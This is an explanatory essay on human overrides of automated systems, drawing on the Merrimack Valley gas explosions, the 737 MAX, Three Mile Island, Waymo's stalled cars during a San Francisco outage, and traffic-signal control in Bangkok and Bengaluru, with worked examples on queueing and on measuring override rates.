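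### Merrimack Valley, 2018

Eight years later, a gas control room responded to its alarms almost at once but had no way to close a valve. On 13 September 2018 a crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, disconnected an old cast-iron gas main. The lines that a nearby regulator station used to measure the network's pressure were still attached to that main, so the regulators detected falling pressure, opened fully and let high-pressure gas into pipes that led straight to people's stoves and boilers. The fires and explosions killed one person and damaged 131 buildings.

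The NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) records that the monitoring centre in Columbus, Ohio, received the first alarm at 4:04 p.m. and a second a minute later. By 4:06 the controller had acknowledged both and phoned the on-call technician in Massachusetts. The controller could do nothing more, because the SCADA system could monitor the pressure but not control the equipment. Lawrence's fire department received its first notification at 4:11.

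At 4:30 a technician reached the faulty station, heard the gas rushing through and shut off the regulators. Shutting down the rest of the network took much longer. The company's field operations leader needed a police escort to get through the traffic and arrived at 5:08. He measured the pressure in a house, recommended a shutdown to his supervisor and then had to ask the engineering department which valves to close. Crews checked each valve with the engineers before turning it. The last one closed at 7:24, three hours and twenty minutes after the first alarm.

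A remote control might not have prevented the fires. The controller would have had only a few minutes to act. Fourteen stations fed the network, but the alarms came from two monitoring points, so the controller could not have identified the faulty station. The controller would have had to shut off all fourteen and leave thousands of homes without gas based on two alarms, which few people would do without asking someone first.

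The NTSB found that the network met every applicable regulation, but it urged the company to post people at critical points during such work, ready to shut the system down. This costs little when the risk is temporary, and it puts the operator beside the control before anything goes wrong. During the first evenings of a new adaptive system, a city could likewise station a technician at the junction with the shortest side road.

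### The valve rules that followed

A 2022 federal rule requires companies to install remote-control or automatic valves, or an equivalent, on most new and entirely replaced large pipelines, according to the *Valve Rule Fact Sheet* from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration. Companies must close these valves as soon as practicable, and no more than 30 minutes after *identifying* a rupture.

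The deadline depends heavily on when the 30-minute limit starts. If it had started when the first PG&E operator recognised the San Bruno rupture, it would have expired at about 6:48, almost an hour before the last valve closed. If it had started at 6:55, when that operator told the dispatch centre which line was feeding the fire, it would have expired at 7:25. At Marshall, Michigan, where Enbridge took more than 17 hours to discover its oil spill, the limit would have started the next day.

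The rule deals with this partly by requiring procedures for recognising a possible rupture. The Alabama Public Service Commission's *Valve Rule Gas Only* (2023), a set of slides for the state's gas companies, lists an unexplained 10% loss of pressure within 15 minutes as one sign. The slides also cover companies that rely on a manual valve. Their 30 minutes must include collecting tools, driving in heavy traffic at the speed limit, walking to the valve and closing it. A traffic agency could time a visit to a signal cabinet in the same way.

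Most existing pipelines are outside the rule. According to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024), PHMSA has taken no position on installing these valves on existing lines, and federal law can be read as preventing it from setting an installation standard for those lines. Companies may also get more time to bring new valves into operation under a PHMSA proposal summarised by the law firm Van Ness Feldman.

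The response to Merrimack Valley is unfinished. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2023) proposed new protections for low-pressure gas networks. *The Distribution Rule Advances*, by the training company EnergyWorldNet, describes the main ones as a second layer of overpressure protection and remote pressure monitoring at new or altered regulator stations. An advisory committee endorsed the core proposals, with conditions, on 28 May 2026. As of July, PHMSA (2026) planned to publish the final rule on 14 December 2026, more than eight years after the accident.

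Remote monitoring would give control room operators more information about the pressure, but it would not let them close a valve. The second layer of protection would do more to prevent another accident like the one in the Merrimack Valley, because it could limit the pressure before anyone in a control room responded.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX could reach an override in a second, but using it could leave them with a wheel too heavy to turn. The aircraft had software called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

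The override was a pair of cut-out switches between the pilots' seats that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing instructed pilots to use them in its checklist for a runaway stabiliser, and after the first crash Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded crews of that checklist. But the thumb switches that pilots used to adjust the stabiliser from their control columns relied on the same motor. On the previous generation of 737s, pilots could use one cut-out switch to disconnect the automatic commands and keep the thumb switches working, but on the MAX either cut-out switch disconnected both.

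After that, the pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel beside their knees, which pulled on cables to the tail. Air pressing on the stabiliser resists this movement with a force that grows roughly with the square of the speed, so at 340 knots it is about 1.85 times as strong as at 250. The force also increases when the pilots pull back on the column, which they have to do if MCAS has pushed the nose down.

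Ethiopian investigators published the sequence of events in their preliminary report in April 2019. The crew used the cut-out switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. Just over a minute later, at roughly the aircraft's maximum operating speed of 340 knots, the first officer tried the trim wheel and said it was not working. The stabiliser later moved electrically again, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed.

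It is disputed whether a better-prepared crew would have recovered. The engines had stayed at take-off power, and the NTSB argued in its comments on Ethiopia's final report that the pilots could have kept control by reducing power and making fuller use of the electric trim. On that view, the override worked if pilots first corrected the trim with the thumb switches and kept the speed down. Operators may not meet such conditions in an emergency, so procedures have to state them prominently and crews have to practise meeting them.

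Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement within about four seconds. Each MCAS activation could last a little over nine seconds, so a pilot who responded that quickly would stop it less than halfway through. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure behind it, which would also set off several warnings. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, longer than a full MCAS activation, and had considered the result catastrophic.

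The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once for each event, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column alone. The revised checklist tells crews that flying more slowly makes the wheel easier to turn and that both pilots may turn it together. Pilots also practise the failure in a simulator. The wheel is unchanged, so most of the improvement comes from making it less likely that pilots will need it.

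Resistance from a machine also affects whether people feel in control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with a car that steered itself and, without warning, headed for a motorcycle. In one mode the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel, and in the other the automation gave way once the driver turned it hard enough. Drivers said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control. The sample was small, with participants in their twenties and thirties from one university, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary. The study also provides little evidence about strength, since no driver faced a wheel that would not turn.

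Testing physical overrides under realistic conditions matters as much here as in nuclear plants, because a valve that turns easily when pressure is equal on both sides may be very stiff when gas is escaping from one side.

### Twenty junctions and one operator

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a district, and 20 junctions run the wrong timing plan when the power returns. The only operator on duty knows what is wrong and has permission to fix it. Opening a junction's page, checking the junction through a camera and starting the right plan takes three minutes per junction.

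The operator finishes the first junction after three minutes and the last after an hour. If every side road fills in twenty minutes and a new plan takes two minutes to have an effect, the operator has to send each command within 18 minutes. That is enough time for six junctions, but the queues at the other fourteen reach the junctions behind them. If the roads fill in four minutes, even the first command is too late.

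Starting with the shortest roads would help somewhat. A second operator would halve the total, and four could finish all 20 junctions within 18 minutes, but few cities keep four signal operators on duty overnight. Sending one plan to the whole group works better. If preparing that command takes the same three minutes, all 20 junctions recover within five minutes.

Even on an ordinary evening, a control room needs some spare capacity. If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time to handle, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before an operator starts on one:

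*Average wait = (ρ × s) / (2 × (1 − ρ))*

Here *s* is the handling time and *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that requests take up. With ten three-minute requests an hour, the operator is busy half the time, and a request waits an average of 1.5 minutes. With 18 an hour, the operator is busy 90% of the time, and the average wait is 13.5 minutes. An 80% increase in requests makes the wait nine times as long, so a manager whose operators are coping comfortably cannot assume they could handle twice as much work.

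The formula assumes that requests are independent of one another. A power cut breaks that assumption, because it generates them all at once.

### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

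Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Occasionally a car sends a request for a confirmation check before it proceeds. With so many signals dark, these requests rose sharply and formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

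Waymo had introduced the checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. A car needs approval before it proceeds, so it waits if nobody answers. Waymo does not state how many requests it received, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited. As an illustration, if one crossing in fifty had led to a request and each request took a minute, staff would have faced 140 minutes of work, much of it at the same time.

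Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have had to free certain cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is hard for remote assistants who treat each car as a separate case. A signal operator has the same problem when several junctions in a row are full.

Waymo paused its service during the outage, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, coordinate with the city and update its training for emergency crews. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, said in the following days that it was looking into the stalled cars.

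Giving the cars more information should reduce the backlog, but it also removes some human checks. The safety of this change depends on how often staff had answered that a car should not proceed. The checks mostly caused delay if that almost never happened, but if they stopped even a few cars from driving into danger, Waymo needs another way to protect against those cases. Waymo's account does not include this figure, but a regulator could ask for it.

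### What approvals and log-ins prevent

Obstacles that delay legitimate overrides, such as log-ins, also stop harmful ones. Without a log-in, anyone could disrupt the signals. In August 2006, during a labour dispute, two Los Angeles traffic engineers broke into the city's signal computer and disrupted the lights at four busy junctions. The Los Angeles Times reported that the city had blocked engineers' access as a precaution and that restoring the system took four days. Both men later pleaded guilty.

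Honest mistakes can be more dangerous. The NTSB's report on Merrimack Valley lists three earlier accidents, in Indiana, Ohio and Illinois, in which operator error let high-pressure gas into a low-pressure network. Checking each valve with an engineer before turning it, as the crews in Massachusetts did, is a sensible way to avoid such errors. If crews shut off the wrong district, someone also has to visit every home before the gas can safely come back on.

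However, an approval can take time without preventing anything. On the day of the San Bruno rupture, PG&E's electrical work at a gas terminal accidentally raised the pressure in the pipeline. The control room had approved the work on a form that did not identify the equipment affected and left the sequence of operations blank. The NTSB found that a properly prepared contingency plan could have reduced or avoided the pressure increase.

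A short delay can make an override fail when the time margin is small. On the lane that fills in four minutes, the operator with a queue alarm and a prepared plan has 40 seconds to spare, so a one-minute phone call to a supervisor makes the plan 20 seconds late. Requiring approval might occasionally catch a mistaken command, but it would also make correct commands too late to help on that lane.

A city can resolve much of this conflict by matching the barrier to how much harm a mistaken command would do and how easily someone could undo it.

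| Command | Result of a mistake | Suitable barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Start a relief plan with a timer | Longer waits on the main road until the timer ends | Confirmation prompt and an automatic log |
| Switch off adaptive control on a corridor | Delays along the corridor until someone reverses it | Confirmation prompt, then a message to the supervisor |
| Change the yellow or red clearance times | Possible crashes for as long as the error remains | A second engineer checks the change first |
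| Shut off gas to a district | Thousands of homes without heating, possibly for days | Approval for planned work, but none once agreed signs of a rupture appear |

Log-ins need a similar exception. Hospitals use "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a restricted patient record in an emergency, alerts a supervisor and records who used it. A traffic agency could set up an emergency account that lets operators use stored plans and end adaptive control, but not change clearance times. A password shared by all operators would be quicker to arrange, but the agency could no longer tell who had sent a command.

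### Making an override easier to use

Thomas Herrmann, who studies how people work with technology, uses "intervenability" to mean that people can step in temporarily without shutting the whole system down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that an interface should show the relevant part of the automated process, suggest possible steps, and let users start, end and revise an intervention quickly. It should also make clear when the automation has resumed.

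The original MCAS failed that last requirement. Pilots could interrupt it with their thumb switches, but it could start again five seconds after they let go, and they got no message when it did. A traffic operator would face a milder version of this problem if adaptive software cancelled a relief plan without warning when the plan's timer ended. A countdown on the screen and an alert before the old timings return would prevent this.

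Herrmann distinguishes interventions by the effort they take. Pausing the automation for a set period is the easiest, and taking over every detail is much harder. Temporarily changing a limit leaves most of the work to the software. These ideas come from examples such as self-parking cars and industrial maintenance, not from experiments with control room staff, but they fit the twenty junctions well. For example, one command could raise the minimum green time on all twenty side roads for half an hour.

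Plans written in advance save time in an emergency because the difficult decisions have already been made. In Merrimack Valley, the man in charge had to phone for a list of valves while houses were burning. A prepared list would have shown him which valves isolated the network. For signals, an engineer can write plans for a blocked bridge, a district where the signals are dark or a side road full of traffic, and give each plan a name that operators will recognise. The engineer also has to keep the plans up to date, since one that omits a recently built junction could be worse than no plan.

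Operators who are given authority in advance don't have to phone for permission before they act. The rule should depend on something the operator can observe. For example, if the detector 150 metres back on the side road has registered standing traffic for a full signal cycle, the operator on duty may start the relief plan without asking anyone. If a county owns the next junction, the county and the operator's agency need to agree on the rule beforehand. US flight rules similarly allow the pilot in command to deviate from them as far as an emergency requires and report afterwards if the FAA asks.

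Operators also need a single command that returns a junction, a corridor or the whole district to its stored fallback timings when no prepared plan fits. They should be able to use it without working out why the software is misbehaving. This is especially useful with a learned controller, because nobody on shift can correct its policy. But one mistaken command could affect a hundred junctions, so the screen should show which ones will change and offer an equally simple way to undo the command.

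These measures achieve little if operators expect to be punished for using them. The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines. The protection has to cover reasonable actions that turn out to be unnecessary. An operator who closes a valve because of the agreed warning signs, and later learns that a gauge was broken, has done what the employer asked. If the company disciplines that operator, the next one will wait for certainty before acting. The protection need not cover sabotage or ignoring the guidelines without a reason, and an automatic log helps to distinguish these from good-faith mistakes.

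An assessor can check much of this in a control room without changing any signals. During a night shift, the assessor asks an operator to start from a locked screen, prepare the relief plan for a particular junction and stop just before sending it. The assessor times this, then asks whether the operator would send the plan without calling anyone, and what would happen if the plan proved unnecessary. The assessor asks the supervisor the same questions separately. If the operator would wait for permission that the supervisor thinks nobody needs, the agency can remove that delay the same day.

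## Measuring how often operators override and whether it helps

Operators who can reach a control and feel free to use it may still make traffic worse. For example, if they lengthen a side road's green light when the road ahead is blocked, they delay the main road without helping anyone. A city therefore needs to know what its operators' overrides achieve. The easiest figure to report is the override rate, the share of operating time or decisions in which operators replace the automation's choice, but it provides little evidence of whether they were right.

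### Police officers at the button

Some of the best evidence on overriding traffic signals comes from police officers who run them by hand. Field studies have found mixed effects on traffic flow, although Parr (2014), in *Analysis and Modeling of Manual Traffic Control for Signalized Intersections*, noted a common assumption that officers greatly improve it because they can see which approach most needs the green.

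Pretty (1974), in *Police control of traffic*, observed officers at a busy junction in Brisbane, Australia. The officers ran long signal cycles, which drivers respected, and generally performed about as well as the automatic signals. Mahalel, Shiftan and Gur (1991) compared officers with an actuated signal and found that officers increased total throughput and the use of available capacity at congested junctions. The researchers attributed most of this advantage to long cycles and argued that automatic control could use the same strategy. If so, a city whose officers outperform its signals may benefit more from a better timing plan than from using officers.

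*Control of Congestion in Highly Saturated Networks* (Quinn, Montgomery and May, 1988) reports a trial in Bangkok in April and May 1987 that compared police and automatic control of signals across several connected roads. The automatic system used fixed timings that the researchers had designed to keep queues from blocking the junctions behind them. At the most critical junction, the police ran cycles of up to about six minutes, while the automatic cycle lasted about three.

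| Average, 3:30 to 6:00 p.m. | Police | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven by all vehicles, per hour | 4,755 km | 4,968 km |
| Time spent by all vehicles, per hour | 413 hours | 477 hours |
| Speed | 11.5 km/h | 10.4 km/h |
| Queue on Rama I Road at the start of green | 426 m | 295 m |

Traffic inside the study area moved faster under the police, but the queue to enter it from Rama I Road was longer. That queue often stretched past the point where Quinn and colleagues began timing vehicles and into another police precinct. They did not measure delay beyond that point, so the police may have sped up traffic inside the area partly by making drivers wait outside it.

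The difference in speed is also not much larger than the variation between days. The comparison covers only four days of police control, when daily averages ranged from 9.9 to 12.5 km/h, and five days of automatic control, when they ranged from 9.8 to 11.2 km/h. More traffic incidents happened during the automatic period. The police also kept one junction under manual control for almost all of that period, and officers elsewhere tended to return to manual control when an incident occurred, despite advice on how to avoid doing so.

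The police may have worked harder because they knew about the survey. In March, when they were unaware of a smaller survey, traffic under police control averaged 8.0 km/h on the main west–east road. In April, during the main survey, it averaged 10.8 km/h, although school holidays may explain part of the increase. Under automatic control, traffic on the same road averaged 8.5 km/h in April and 9.6 km/h in May, after schools had reopened. Traffic was therefore faster under the police in April, but when schools were open, it was faster under automatic control in May than under the police in March.

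For *Quantifying the Effects of Manual Traffic Control on Evacuation Corridors*, Wolshon and Parr (2015) filmed four junctions near football stadiums in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Miami Gardens, Florida, around five games. Their 320 hours of video included 26 hours and 27 minutes of officers controlling the signals with a push-button. Officers gave the longest greens to the busiest approach and were more likely to end a green when a gap of more than four seconds opened in the traffic.

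Wolshon and Parr built a statistical model of these habits that estimates, for each second, the probability that an officer would press the button. They used the model to control one junction at a time in a simulated evacuation of a city with 41 junctions. They tried four locations, six evacuation scenarios and two versions of manual control, and compared each result with that of an actuated signal.

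Manual control reduced average delay in 20 of the 48 comparisons and increased it in 28. The largest reduction was 12% and the largest increase 14%. Manual control reduced delay in 11 of 12 comparisons at the city-centre junction, but in only 9 of 36 at the other three locations. Wolshon and Parr recommend manual control just upstream of a bottleneck or at closely spaced signals that aren't coordinated, and an actuated signal where traffic is moderate and fairly balanced.

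These results are evidence against a blanket assumption that officers do better. US guidance on evacuations around nuclear plants, which Wolshon and Parr quote, lets planners generally assume that junctions with officers "operate most efficiently". The results come from an imaginary road network, though, so they don't show whether the officers in Baton Rouge improved traffic after the games.

Parr and Wolshon (2015) wrote in a later report, *Manual Traffic Control for Planned Special Events and Emergencies*, that nobody had systematically measured when, where and how agencies should use manual control. That slightly understates what the Bangkok trial did, but no study gives a figure for the benefit of manual control that another city could use as is.

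### Long cycles and the people they delay

A junction loses time whenever the signals change, because one stream of traffic has to stop and clear before the next gets moving. Longer cycles mean fewer changes. The standard formula for the traffic that the busiest lanes can carry is:

*Capacity = s × (C − L) / C*

Here *s* is the flow while traffic is moving on green, *C* is the cycle length and *L* is the time lost in each cycle. If a junction loses 20 seconds per cycle, traffic moves for 83% of a two-minute cycle and 94% of a six-minute cycle, so the longer cycle raises capacity by about 13%.

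The formula assumes that vehicles cross the stop line at the same rate throughout a long green, but Mahalel and colleagues measured a significant decline. FHWA's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* describes one cause at a junction in Virginia with a three-minute green. Once the front of the queue had cleared, drivers turning right could move from the right-hand through lane into a separate turning lane, which left gaps behind them. The sixtieth vehicle in that through lane crossed about 35 seconds later than the standard model predicts, while the left lane stayed close to the prediction.

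FHWA also cites Canadian measurements in which flow fell from about 2,000 vehicles an hour to 1,800 after the first 30 seconds of green. If the imagined junction has two equal greens and the same drop in flow, the six-minute cycle raises capacity by only 8%.

The gain from longer cycles may disappear on a real road. Day, Sturdevant and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting the Cycle Length—Lost Time Question With Critical Lane Analysis*, tried cycles of 80 to 135 seconds at a congested junction in Indianapolis over ten weeks. The formula predicts about 14% more traffic at 135 seconds than at 80, but throughput stayed at around 1,400 vehicles an hour per lane and was slightly lower at 135 seconds. This was only one junction, and its longest cycle was less than half as long as the longest police cycles in Bangkok. Still, an agency should measure throughput before crediting an officer's long greens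 with an improvement.

Long cycles also make some people wait much longer. If the Walk signal comes on once per cycle for ten seconds, a pedestrian who arrives at a random moment waits an average of 50 seconds in a two-minute cycle and 2 minutes 50 seconds in a six-minute cycle.

On the imagined side road, the relief plan gives 28 seconds of green every two minutes. Tripling every timing keeps the same share of green but leaves 4 minutes 36 seconds between greens. About 28 cars arrive in that time, and the road holds 30. The lane that fills in four minutes would do even worse, because at its peak flow a red light of 1 minute 43 seconds fills it from empty.

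The junction also releases its traffic in long bursts that neighbouring signals on two-minute cycles cannot clear in one green. According to FHWA, serving a long queue eventually causes more delay to competing movements than it saves on the approach with the queue. An officer watching that queue shrink may not notice when this happens.

### Bengaluru's 5%

Bengaluru, India, launched camera-based adaptive traffic signals in May 2024. According to official figures reported by Deccan Herald later that year, signals at the first 60 junctions ran automatically 90% of the time and manually 5% of the time, mainly to let VIPs or ambulances through. The other 5% is unexplained. *How Bengaluru rewired its traffic signals to beat gridlock* (Singh, 2025), written while Singh was the city's police commissioner, gives a figure of less than 5% for manual overrides, "even during peak hours".

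Both are official claims, and nobody outside the police appears to have checked them. It is also unclear what the second figure is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of time, 5% of a day is 72 minutes, enough to run a junction by hand for a whole evening rush hour. Singh's remark about peak hours seems to rule that out as a typical pattern, but it could still happen at a few junctions without showing in a citywide average. Across 60 junctions, 5% could mean 72 minutes a day at each one or three junctions under manual control all day.

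The reasons for the overrides matter too. An officer who stops traffic for a minister's convoy is not correcting the software, so those minutes of manual control are not evidence of how often it fails. The override rate can also fall even if the software times signals for ordinary traffic no better than before. The Tribune's *Bengaluru traffic police win award for best use of big data analytics* reports that a newer platform supports priority for more than 300 ambulances. If officers no longer have to switch signals by hand for those ambulances, manual operation declines.

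According to The Tribune, adaptive control now covers 169 junctions and average speeds have risen by 15–20%. The speed figure comes from the submission for a government award and does not separate the signals' effect from that of other measures.

In 2025 Deccan Herald reported complaints that signals at several junctions were skipping the amber light and changing straight from green to red. Drivers described near-collisions, and one rider said the police had fined him twice. Bhaskar Rao, a former police commissioner, blamed officers who repeatedly switched the signals by hand to clear traffic. But some commuters had seen the same fault while the cameras were setting the timings, which manual switching would not explain.

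A senior traffic official acknowledged a problem at some junctions, while the head of the traffic police said nobody had told him about it. The official thus partly admitted that ambers were missing, but Rao's explanation remains an allegation. The manual button on common US signal controllers cannot shorten the amber, so if Rao is right, Bengaluru's controllers either work differently or have a fault.

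Another possibility is that a controller went to all-red without showing amber first, which would match what drivers described. A draft standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) describes an all-red display for abrupt changes, such as the switch from manual to automatic control. An engineer could check this by comparing the recorded length of each amber in manual mode, in automatic mode and during the switch between them, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

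Hindustan Times' *Gurugram smart signals struggle in rush hours, cops switch to manual mode* quotes a senior traffic officer in Gurugram, near Delhi, who said that staff regularly switch off the automatic timings and follow no specific protocol. An official responsible for the signals said that the cameras detect vehicles within 20 to 30 metres. That is about four cars at seven metres per car, so an officer at the roadside may have good reason to intervene. The same official said that the aim was zero manual intervention. Under that target, fewer overrides always count as an improvement, even when an override would have helped.

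### Same rate, different performance

Suppose a city reviews 1,000 one-hour periods at its junctions and finds that an override was needed in 40. Operators overrode the software in 50 periods, but an override was needed in only 20 of those.

| | Override needed | Override not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators overrode | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Operators did not override | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

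The override rate is 5%. Operators missed half of the needed overrides, and 60% of the ones they made were unnecessary. Another team could have the same rate after catching all 40 problems and making ten unnecessary overrides. A third could have it after making 50 overrides, all of them unnecessary.

Overall accuracy is just as misleading. These operators made the right choice in 950 of the 1,000 periods, but never overriding would have been right in 960. Overrides could still leave the city better off, because missing a needed override and making an unnecessary one can do very different amounts of harm.

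Suppose a needed override saves drivers a total of 60 hours of delay and an unnecessary one adds 20. The operators' 20 needed overrides save 1,200 hours and their 30 unnecessary ones add 600, so they save drivers 600 hours overall even though most of their overrides are unnecessary. The net saving would be zero if each unnecessary override added 40 hours. The 20 missed overrides would have saved another 1,200 hours, so in this case the city would gain more by helping operators notice problems than by discouraging unnecessary overrides.

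A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. If it falls from 5% to 2%, the software may have improved, or operators may have become complacent or grown tired of explaining their overrides to a supervisor.

### What an assessor needs in the log

To fill in the table above, an assessor needs a record of each override and of the hours when nobody intervened. The next table shows an entry for the imagined side road, where the queue started at 17:20.

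| Item | Example | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Detector 150 m back occupied from 17:34; command sent at 17:36 | Shows how long the operator took |
| Trigger | Queue alarm | Separates corrections from convoys and ambulances |
| Person | Operator 4, control room | Shows who had the authority and the workload |
| Automation's choice | 18 seconds of green; software version 3.2 | Shows what the operator replaced |
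| Command | Relief plan, 28 seconds of green, 30-minute timer | Allows others to reconstruct the override |
| Effect | Side-road queue gone at 18:00; delay on the main road and neighbouring roads | Shows who gained and who lost |
| Return to automatic | 18:06, by timer | Reveals overrides that someone forgot to cancel |
| After the return | 21 cars queuing again at 18:20 | Shows whether the problem came back |

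The system can fill in most of this automatically. Operators should only have to choose the trigger from a short list, since a long form would give them another reason not to override.

The control room's software may not record an officer turning a switch in the cabinet, so the signal controller has to record manual operation. In Indianapolis, Day and colleagues used a standard controller that logged signal changes and detector readings for the whole trial. Wolshon and Parr had to reconstruct their record from video, noting every signal change, gap in traffic and blockage ahead. The same list would be useful for judging an officer's decisions.

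The software version matters even more for a learned controller, because override data combined from before and after a retraining may not describe the current system.

The hardest cases to record are those in which an operator should have intervened but didn't. The example has 20 of them among 950 periods, so a random sample of 95 would contain about two. A better method is to search the detector data for periods when a queue filled the side road or buses took unusually long, review all of those, and then check a random sample of the rest for problems the search missed.

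Reviewers also need a definition of "needed" before they start. For example, an override might count as needed if the queue would otherwise have reached the upstream junction and an available command could have prevented it. Reviewers should see only what the operator could have seen at the time, and should not know whether the operator acted. Otherwise they may judge the decision by its outcome. If the operator's screen showed no queue, the reviewers should record a missed override but attribute it to the display.

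Even a complete log doesn't show that an override caused an improvement. Operators tend to intervene when a queue is at its longest, and many such queues would have shortened anyway. A before-and-after comparison includes that shortening in the measured effect of the override.

A randomized trial would be more reliable. On randomly chosen evenings, operators could use the relief plan as soon as the queue alarm sounded. On the other evenings, they would leave the software in control unless the queue came close to the junction behind. Including both kinds of evening in each week would spread rain, holidays and roadworks more evenly between them than in Bangkok, where the police and automatic periods mostly ran in separate weeks. The city would also need to measure delays to pedestrians and on surrounding roads, and run the trial for weeks rather than days.

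### The case for restricting overrides

The strongest argument for restricting overrides is that operators can stop a safety system that is working correctly. This happened at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape.

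About two minutes after the accident began, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor's cooling system. Within another three minutes, the operators had switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction. Water continued to escape for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted, although little radiation reached the public. A presidential commission reported in October 1979 that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the staff had kept the emergency cooling running in the early stages.

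The operators had the authority to reduce the flow, could reach the controls, and saw the pumps respond as intended. The override worked by the usual tests, but reducing the flow was the wrong decision.

If operators' judgement stays the same, better automation makes a larger share of their overrides unnecessary. In the traffic example, operators correctly left the software alone in 97% of the periods that needed no override, but those periods were so common that unnecessary overrides still outnumbered useful ones. If the city improved the software so that only 4 periods in 1,000 needed an override, the same operators would make about 2 useful overrides and 31 unnecessary ones. They would also get less practice at recognising a real problem.

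The usual reply is that misleading information caused the error at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another instrument showed water rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. The operators' training had stressed the danger of letting this tank fill completely, so they cut the flow of cooling water. But the relief valve, at the top of the tank, was still open, and water was escaping through it. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself, and more than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

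Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already made the same mistake in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and they reduced the emergency cooling too soon. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was not damaged because it was running at low power. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors later urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. When two crews with similar instruments and training make the same error, replacing the crew is unlikely to prevent it from happening again.

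This reply defends the operators better than it defends the override. If designers cannot be sure that their instruments are right, they have a reason to stop people from switching off emergency cooling because of a single reading. Whether an override helps depends on whether the operator or the automation has better information about the particular hazard. At Three Mile Island, the pumps started because of falling pressure, which correctly indicated that the system was losing water. At a junction where a detector has failed, an operator with a working camera has better information than the software.

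At 6:22 a.m., staff at Three Mile Island also ended the leak by closing a backup valve behind the one that had stuck. No automatic system would have done this. A rule against all manual intervention would have kept the emergency cooling running, but it would also have prevented staff from closing the valve.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded more narrowly. In April 1979 it instructed plants of this design to leave emergency cooling running once it had started automatically, until stated conditions were met. These usually required the coolant to be at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the cooling, but they needed better evidence first.

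A traffic agency could similarly require operators to check a camera for a blockage ahead before sending a relief plan. It could then use the log to judge whether the check was worthwhile. Suppose the check prevents 15 of the 30 unnecessary overrides but makes 5 of the 20 useful ones too late to help. Using the delay figures assumed earlier, it would save 300 hours and add 300, for no net benefit. The agency would do better to show the camera picture beside the queue alarm, so that the check takes a few seconds and fewer useful overrides arrive late.

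## Keeping manual skills and testing the override

A log of overrides covers only what happens often enough to record. It won't help much when a faulty update forces a city to switch off its adaptive software everywhere, because that may happen once in ten years. Something else then has to run the signals, and the people on duty have to do work they may not have done since their training.

### What takes over at a junction

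Suppose the main road has one lane in each direction, each carrying 600 vehicles an hour, and 360 cars an hour arrive on the side road. If the adaptive software stops, a stored timing plan, flashing lights or a police officer can take its place. If the power has failed too, the signals go dark.

The stored relief plan gives the side road 28 seconds of green per cycle and lets out 420 cars an hour, so the queue shrinks. An old plan with 18 seconds lets out only 270, the same number as the adaptive software did, so switching off the software would not help the side road.

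Flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road makes the side-road queue worse. Suppose a side-road driver needs a seven-second gap in the main-road traffic, and each car following through the same gap needs another three and a half seconds. The standard formula for junctions without signals then gives the side road a capacity of about 170 cars an hour. The queue would fill the side road in less than ten minutes, half the time it took under the adaptive software.

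With flashing red on every approach, drivers take turns. If each approach releases one vehicle every ten seconds, the side road just keeps up, but the queue in each direction on the main road grows by four vehicles a minute. Dark signals have a similar effect in places such as California, where drivers must treat them as an all-way stop. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should treat a junction with dark signals as unmarked, so nobody has priority. At night, drivers may not notice an unlit signal.

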